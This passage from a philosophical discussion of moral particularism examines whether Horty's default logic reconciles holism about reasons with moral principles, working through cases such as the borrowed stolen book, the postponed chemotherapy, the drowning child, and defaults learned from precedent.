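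Dancy has another reply to the claim that holism and principles are compatible. He argues that holism would make any principles "cosmic accidents". If each reason depends on its context, it would be a coincidence for all the reasons to fall into a pattern that a principle could describe. According to the encyclopedia entry on the debate, generalists usually answer that this depends on what explains the pattern. If goodness simply *is* non-malicious pleasure, then it is no accident that pleasure makes things good only when it is not malicious. Horty could similarly answer that defaults explain why considerations are reasons, rather than merely summarising a pattern among them. But he and Dancy disagree about whether general rules do explain reasons, so this reply works only for someone who already accepts Horty's account.

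Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reached the same negative conclusion without default logic. In 2005 they argued that holism does not support particularism, because it leaves open whether we can codify how context affects reasons. One of their examples, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is Kant. On their reading, he thinks that promoting someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme moral principle, and otherwise does not count at all. This view of happiness is holistic, although few philosophers are more firmly committed to principles than Kant.

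This example, which comes from an actual moral theory, shows that holism and principles are compatible. But its principle includes the condition on happiness. Horty's defaults can stay short because other defaults handle the exceptions, and his definitions determine the result when several defaults apply at once. Someone who discovers a new exception can add a default without rewriting the old one.

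A particularist could repair the argument from holism by adding the premise that nobody can codify the conditions under which a feature is a reason. McNaughton and Rawling point out that both particularists and holists might accept this, at least for conditions stated in non-moral terms. The premise would rule out a complete list of exceptions, and therefore a complete default theory, but not a true default such as L → R, which does not list its exceptions. The argument against principles would then depend mostly on the new premise, and holism alone gives no reason to accept it.

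### Why claims about reasons depend on everything else

A particularist may still feel that we need to explain why exceptions are open-ended. However much we know about a situation, some further fact could always stop a consideration from being a reason. Schroeder (2008), in *holism, weight, and undercutting*, argues that this is typical of general claims. No partial description of the world guarantees that all swans are white, since there may be a black one somewhere else, but nobody concludes from this that there are no true generalisations about swans.

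He first applies the idea to claims about what people ought to do. If what I ought to do depends on the balance of all my reasons, then a list of some of them can never settle it. He then extends it to claims about individual reasons in two steps:

- When people call something a reason, they usually convey that it is a fairly weighty one, because very weak reasons are seldom worth mentioning.
- A reason's weight depends on the absence of anything that would reduce it, and the claim that there is no such thing is a general claim.

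Together these explain why ordinary claims about reasons seem to depend on the whole situation, even if only the weight of reasons does.

Schroeder supports the first step with a well-known example from epistemology. You see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and hurry away, which is a good reason to believe that he stole it. If Tom has an identical twin, Tim, many philosophers judge that what you saw is no longer a reason to believe this. But if there is also a third identical sibling, Tam, concluding that Tom is the thief would be a worse mistake than if there were only two. So your evidence must still have some force in the case of the twins, and philosophers overlook this force because it is weak. Schroeder suggests that complete undercutting may be the limiting case of this weakening.

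A simple calculation supports his view of the siblings but not a general denial of undercutting. If *n* identical siblings were equally likely to be at the library, your evidence gives Tom a 1/*n* chance of being the thief. This chance shrinks as *n* grows, but it never reaches zero and stays higher than a random stranger's. For the colour drug, suppose that an object is equally likely to be red or blue, and that its apparent colour is correct with probability *p*. If it looks red, the probability that it is red is also *p*. When *p* is 1/2, looking red is no evidence either way, and when *p* is zero, as with Dancy's drug, looking red shows that the object is blue. This fits McNaughton and Rawling's suggestion that a reason's strength can be seen as passing through zero when the reason switches from supporting a conclusion to opposing it. In the drug case, then, the appearance does stop being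 a reason to believe that the object is red.

Schroeder presents his account as an improvement on the threshold in Horty's 2007 paper, below which a consideration was not a reason. Schroeder's threshold is the point at which a reason becomes too weak to be worth mentioning, so he can explain where it comes from and why it varies between conversations. This advantage matters less now that Horty has replaced the threshold with Out. But Schroeder also praises the 2007 paper for showing how facts about reasons could be general facts, and the later theory keeps this feature. L is a reason for R only if *nothing* among the facts and accepted conclusions excludes δ1. This condition covers everything in the scenario, so some further fact could always overturn the claim that L is a reason for R, even though δ1 is a general rule.

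### Does Dancy have a coherent notion of a reason?

Berker's objection to Dancy is more ambitious than Horty's. Berker argues that holism becomes incoherent when particularists combine it with non-combinatorialism, his name for their claim that no finite formula describes how the reasons in a situation combine to make an act right or wrong. He says that a reason arises from some feature of an act and contributes to the overall verdict. Particularists make both the source of a reason and its contribution depend on context in ways that nobody can codify, so it becomes unclear what they mean by calling something a reason.

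One of several explanations Berker considers is that a reason for an act is a feature that would make the act right if no other feature were relevant. But if lying would determine whether an act was right whenever nothing else was relevant, it would do so for every lie, and so would always count the same way, which holism denies. Dancy also rejects this test, comparing it to judging a footballer's contribution by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field.

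Another test is whether the act would be less right without the feature. For a holist this test is unreliable, because removing one feature may change the reasons that other features provide. In Dancy's example, friendship may be a reason to do something for a friend, even though doing the same thing for someone who is not a friend would be even better.

The remaining options are to say that a reason counts in favour of an act's being right, or simply in favour of the act. Berker thinks that both make sense only if reasons combine in a suitable way. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the weights of two reasons, positive if they favour an act and negative if they oppose it. Suppose *r*₁ is −3 and *r*₂ is 1. If the total support for the act is *r*₁ + *r*₂, the first reason lowers it from 1 to −2. If the total is (*r*₁)³ + *r*₂, the first reason lowers it to −26, so it still counts against the act. But if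 the total is (*r*₁)² + *r*₂, the first reason raises it from 1 to 10, and it would be very strange to call that a reason against the act. Particularists need to rule out combinations of this last kind, and Berker doubts that they can know enough to do so while denying that any finite formula describes how reasons combine.

This is a serious challenge, but it does not prove that the particularist's notion is incoherent. Suppose the total is *a r*₁ + *r*₂, where *a* is a positive number that no finite formula defines. Such numbers exist because there are more real numbers than finite formulas. Reasons for the act would always raise the total and reasons against it would always lower it, although nobody could write down the exact rule. So reasons can count consistently for or against acts even if non-combinatorialism is true. Berker's better point is that it seems odd to claim that we can know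 this one general fact about how reasons combine, but not enough others to arrive at a formula.

Horty's theory shows how a holist can avoid the problem by giving up non-combinatorialism. What counts as a reason varies with the facts, but the definitions of conflict, defeat and binding defaults fix how reasons lead to a conclusion. Berker expects committed particularists to reject this solution, because it requires general principles about how reasons combine. He suggests that they might do better to stop treating individual reasons as fundamental and say that the whole situation makes an act right or wrong. But holism is a thesis about individual reasons, so particularists who followed this suggestion would lose their main argument against principles.

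## Are defaults moral principles? The borrowed book and the drowning child

In the cases so far, someone had already chosen the defaults. Another of Dancy's examples shows how much depends on that choice. In it, I borrow a book from you and then learn that you stole it from the library. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but Dancy holds that here I have no reason to return it to you.

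Let B mean that I borrowed the book from you, S that you stole it from the library, Y that I return it to you and L that I return it to the library. Y and L are incompatible, so each entails that the other is false. The facts are B and S, and there are two defaults to consider:

δ1 = B → Y
δ2 = S → L

Horty distinguishes five readings of the case:

| Reading | Proper scenarios | Verdict | Is B a reason for Y? |
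|---|---|---|---|
| δ1 alone | {δ1} | return it to you | yes, unopposed |
| δ1 stronger than δ2 | {δ1} | return it to you | yes, and it wins |
| Neither stronger | {δ1} and {δ2} | a conflict | yes |
| δ2 stronger than δ1 | {δ2} | return it to the library | yes, but it loses |
| δ1 excluded, by δ3 = S → Out(δ1) | {δ2, δ3} | return it to the library | no |

Only the fifth reading agrees with Dancy. The fourth gives the same verdict about the book, but on it I still have a reason to return the book to you, and so perhaps something to apologise for. As with the colour-swapping drug, we can separate the two readings by excluding δ2, for instance because the library no longer wants the book. I should then return the book to you on the fourth reading, but I still have no reason to on the fifth.

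All five readings are consistent, and the logic doesn't favour any of them. Two people can use it to find exactly where they disagree: over whether the theft matters, how much it matters, or whether it cancels your claim. A particularist can accept this and add that we still need judgement to choose a reading. Horty can reply that the choice has consequences for other cases. If δ3 is an instance of a general rule about stolen goods, whoever accepts it must say the same about a stolen bicycle or explain the difference, though explaining it will also take judgement.

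### Broken duties and a postponed treatment

Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, agrees with Horty that holism is compatible with general rules. He models the borrowed book example by ranking δ2 above δ1, and takes this to show that B is no longer a reason to return the book to you. Like Thomason in his summary of Horty's book, he counts only the premises of accepted defaults as reasons, so he cannot distinguish the fourth reading from the fifth.

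Parent's main addition is a second source of holism, the duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, I ought to go and help my neighbours. If I go, I ought to tell them I am coming, and if I do not go, I ought not to tell them. Parent argues that my obligation to go is normally a reason to tell them. Once it is settled that I am not going, I am still obliged to go, but that obligation is no longer a reason to tell them.

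The three unranked defaults ⊤ → G, G → T and ¬G → ¬T give the right verdicts, where G stands for going and T for telling. If there are no facts, the reasoner accepts the first two. If ¬G is a fact, he accepts only the third. But this formalization is weak evidence for holism. The second default's premise, G, is false when I stay at home, and even an atomist agrees that something false gives no reason. In Parent's informal description, the obligation persists while its force changes. That does support holism, but none of the defaults has that obligation as its premise.

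Parent also describes a case in which Horty's theory and his own disagree. A cancer patient's clinical data (A) support giving chemotherapy on schedule (C). They also give a weaker reason to postpone it. Anyone who receives chemotherapy on schedule should also get a drug that keeps the white blood cell count safe (K), and this requirement is the strongest of the three:

δ1 = A → ¬C
δ2 = A → C
δ3 = C → K
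δ1 < δ2 < δ3

If the drug is available, both theories imply that the doctor should give chemotherapy with the drug. If the patient is allergic to it, ¬K is a fact. In Horty's theory, this fact contradicts δ3's conclusion, so δ3 is conflicted and drops out. The only proper scenario is {δ2}, and the chemotherapy goes ahead without the drug. Parent's theory selects the best-ranked of the largest sets of norms that a person could follow together, given the facts. This set is {δ1, δ3}, so the doctor postpones the treatment and avoids breaking the most important norm.

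Parent suggests that Horty's method works better for belief than for action. Students are normally adults and adults are normally employed, but learning that a student is unemployed is no reason to doubt that she is an adult. By contrast, if starting a treatment would create a requirement that a doctor cannot meet, the doctor has a reason not to start it. If Parent is right, Dancy and Horty are wrong to assume that reasons for belief and reasons for action share one logic.

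To avoid the problem, Horty suggested to Parent replacing C → K with an unconditional default whose conclusion is "if C, then K", and rewriting the other two defaults in the same way. This gives the right verdict but also permits unwanted backwards reasoning. Suppose I should wear a raincoat if it rains and my best suit if it doesn't. If my suit is at the laundry, the rewritten defaults imply that I should wear a raincoat whatever the weather.

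A simpler repair is to add the default A ∧ ¬K → ¬C and rank it above δ2. A textbook that Parent quotes contains a similar rule, under which doctors should postpone chemotherapy if the white cell count falls below 3,500 per cubic millimetre. The new default produces the right verdict, but someone has to foresee the problem and write the default, whereas Parent derives the verdict from the original three norms. Both theories consist of general rules, so the difference between them does not support particularism. It does count against the idea that Horty's definitions always determine the right result once we have listed and ranked the relevant considerations.

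### Reasons that "arrive switched on"

Dancy uses the word "default" in his own way, for reasons that "arrive switched on", although circumstances can switch them off. Other reasons need a suitable context to switch them on. He needs a distinction like this because particularists set almost no limit on what can be a reason. Margaret Little, another particularist, mentions shoelace colour as an example. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, discuss the worry that having so few limits puts shoelace colour morally on a level with pain.

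Dancy takes a default reason to be one that needs no enabling condition. McKeever and Ridge reply that every reason needs at least one, since nobody has a reason to do what they cannot do. The problem remains even if we set aside conditions that apply to all reasons. Suppose that pain counts against an act unless the pain is part of an athletic achievement or a deserved punishment. Then the absence of both is an enabling condition. By this argument, any reason that can lose its force in some circumstances needs an enabling condition, so the only default reasons are those that never vary, whereas Dancy wanted to distinguish between reasons that do vary.

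Horty's theory offers a partial defence of the distinction. A default is triggered only if its premise follows from what the reasoner has established. The reasoner doesn't first have to rule out exclusions, because an exclusion takes effect only if it also follows. If all I know is that I made a promise, a default with the premise "I promised" is triggered, even if duress would exclude it, but a default with the premise "I promised and nobody forced me" is not. The theory can also represent a consideration that is initially switched off, as in the case of the colour-swapping drug, by excluding a default until a further fact lifts the exclusion.

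This defence raises two problems for Dancy. It makes the distinction depend on what to conclude from incomplete information, whereas he meant it to reflect the nature of pain itself. It also uses general rules. If "promising is a default reason" means that a promise gives a reason unless something interferes, then it is a principle of the kind Horty defends.

Mark Lance and Little instead draw the distinction in terms of understanding. To understand why lying is acceptable in the board game Diplomacy, one must know that the players agreed to the game in a setting where lying counts against an act. McKeever and Ridge answer that this test does not pick out the important reasons. Pleasure is surely one of them, but a puritan who thinks pleasure never counts in favour of anything can still understand why sadistic pleasure counts against an act.

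They prefer a pragmatic account, in which a default reason is one that people in a conversation can take for granted. This account needs no principles, but it makes the status of pain depend on local conditions. Among creatures with hard shells who felt pain only during athletic effort, pain might not be a default reason against anything. Shoelace colour would be a default reason in a place where it usually mattered and everyone knew that it did. Particularists could accept this, although it gives them a weaker distinction between pain and shoelace colour than they wanted.

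Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that default reasons support neither particularism nor generalism. He imagines a "Nasty World" in which people are so deceitful that they normally obtain promises by manipulation. A promise there could still be a reason by default, meaning a reason unless something undermines it, even though something normally would. So being a reason by default does not entail normally being a reason. How often a promise gives a reason depends on what people are like, and no theory of reasons should settle that. By the same argument, generalists need not claim that any reason holds in every case.

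### The drowning child

Väyrynen prefers hedged principles, which have a built-in "unless" clause. In his version, each principle also has a normative basis, which explains both why a consideration is a reason and when it stops being one. Suppose promises matter because they sustain a useful social practice. Keeping promises obtained by manipulation does not sustain a useful practice, so manipulation belongs in the "unless" clause. Because the basis determines the exceptions, a generalist cannot add whichever ones are convenient, and the clause need not be a finite list.

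In *Moral Principles*, Knoks compares hedged and contributory principles using simplified versions of Horty's logic. In one example, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you see a child drowning in a shallow pond. If you rescue her, you will miss the dinner. On both views, you ought to save the child. On the contributory view, the promise favours going to dinner, the child's danger favours the rescue, and the second reason is stronger in this case. On the hedged view, you ought to keep your promise unless a child is drowning, so the two principles never really conflict.

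Knoks proves that these seemingly rival accounts of principles are equivalent in his models. To turn ranked contributory rules into hedged ones, he finds, for each rule, every conflicting rule that is at least as strong. He then adds the premises of those conflicting rules to the original rule's "unless" clause. The promise rule thus gets the clause "unless a child is drowning". The reverse procedure recovers the ranking from the clauses. The translation preserves which considerations are reasons, which considerations defeat them, and what the agent ought to do.

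This result weakens one of Dancy's objections to hedged principles, that they cannot explain why a defeated reason still has some force. In Knoks's model, your promise remains a reason even when the hedge stops it from creating an obligation, so you may still owe your friend an explanation. But the equivalence holds only for simple cases, where every conflict has a resolution and rules do not form chains, as they can in Horty's theory. The ranking also applies only to a particular situation. Knoks allows that a promise may outrank helping someone in other cases, so a particularist can ask what determines the ranking in each. Horty's extended theory can derive the ranking from further defaults about priorities, but someone has to supply those too.

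Contributory principles alone cannot account for a promise made under threat, which seems to give no reason at all rather than a weak one. Knoks considers a mixed view for such cases, in which contributory principles also have hedges. He notes that Horty's exclusionary defaults work similarly, since X → Out(δ) resembles adding "unless X" to δ. Horty's principles therefore fit the mixed view, except that he states the exceptions in separate rules.

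Knoks offers a proof that mixed and hedged theories are also equivalent, provided that no rule's hedge contains the premise of a conflicting rule. But his translation fails when something undercuts the stronger of two conflicting rules. Suppose you ought to rescue the child unless a lifeguard is already swimming out to her, and one is. In the mixed theory, the rescue rule doesn't apply, so nothing outweighs your promise and you ought to go to dinner. But the translated promise rule has the hedge "unless a child is drowning". The child is still drowning, so this rule doesn't apply either, and you have no obligation to do anything.

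Lengthening the hedge to "unless a child is drowning and no lifeguard is on the way" creates another problem. A hedge takes effect only if the facts establish its condition. If you did not know whether a lifeguard was on the way, both rules would apply and you would have two incompatible obligations. Horty's theory gives the right answer in both situations, because an excluded default cannot defeat another, and exclusion requires positive information. So a set of short defaults is not always an abbreviation of a set of hedged principles.

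### Stealing is wrong and tigers are striped

Another objection to treating moral principles as defaults concerns their grammar. "Stealing is wrong" resembles "tigers are striped", which linguists call a generic. Generics can be true despite exceptions, and their meaning does not specify how many. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only some ducks do, and "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true although very few do. The truth of the mosquito generic does not justify inferring that a particular mosquito has the virus. We may infer that an unseen tiger has stripes, but only because we also know that nearly all tigers have them. According to the objection, if moral principles are generics, then knowing that stealing is wrong does not by itself justify concluding, even by default, that a particular theft is wrong.

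The mosquito example shows that a true generic need not correspond to a good default. Horty can accept this, since his defaults are rules for reasoning, not English sentences, and a sensible person would not adopt the rule about mosquitoes. But he then needs some ground other than the truth of the generic for adopting the rule about stealing.

The mosquito rule would be a prediction, and predictions need support from frequencies. A moral default can identify what counts against an act, as when taking someone's property wrongs them, so the frequency of wrongful thefts is not obviously the right ground for it. In the Nasty World, a promise obtained without manipulation is still a reason to do what one promised, however rare such promises are.

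The objection is stronger when information is incomplete. A default in Horty's theory also lets someone draw a conclusion when they know of nothing that interferes. In the Nasty World, a person who knew only that she had made a promise should not conclude that she ought to keep it. Väyrynen distinguishes reasons that hold unless something undermines them from assumptions that we may make when we have no evidence against them. Horty's theory can represent this distinction by excluding the promise default until the person establishes that nobody manipulated her. But she cannot use the logic to determine whether her world requires this precaution.

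### Learning defaults from cases

People presumably find out such things from experience, but they then face Thomason's problem of telling exceptions from counter-evidence. He points out that individuals have to learn their rules, unlike a legislature, which can draft them. We have good models of how people learn probabilities, but he denies that defaults are probabilities, even very high ones. In Väyrynen's example, "Turtles live to a grand old age" is true although most turtles die soon after hatching, so we would wrongly reject it if we went by counting long-lived turtles.

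Väyrynen's idea of a normative basis suggests a test for moral defaults. A case is an exception if the reason for having the principle explains why the principle does not apply there. Otherwise, the case is evidence against the principle. If we should return a borrowed book because the lender has a right to it, the theft explains why the lender's claim lapses, which supports Dancy's reading. If we should return it because we gave our word, the theft does not so clearly cancel the obligation, and the fourth reading is more plausible. The test only helps someone who already knows why the principle holds.

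In his later work on legal precedent, Horty addresses the related problem of how courts can be bound by rules they are free to modify. He illustrates it with two parents who treat each other's decisions as precedents. Emma, who is nine, has finished her homework but not her dinner. Jo lets her stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks to stay up too, but he has finished neither his dinner nor his homework, and Jack refuses. Jack narrows Jo's rule to "children aged nine or over can stay up, unless they have not done their homework".

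Raz formulated two conditions that limit such changes. A later court may only narrow an earlier rule, and the narrower rule must still support the decisions that courts based on the earlier one. Jack's change meets both conditions. He could not have added "unless they have not finished their dinner", because Emma had not finished hers. Under these conditions, people cannot invent exceptions at will, and a rule can guide later decisions before anyone knows all its exceptions. Horty argues that default logic can express such constraints.

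In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) applies a similar idea to artificial agents. The agents learn Horty's defaults and priorities from a "moral judge" who corrects their decisions in particular cases. The method relies on the judge to recognise the right answers.

Courts can build on past decisions because those decisions have authority even if they were mistaken. Moral judgements about past cases do not have this kind of authority. Someone who meets a case that does not fit a moral default can add an exception or give up the default, but she can also conclude that she has misjudged the case.
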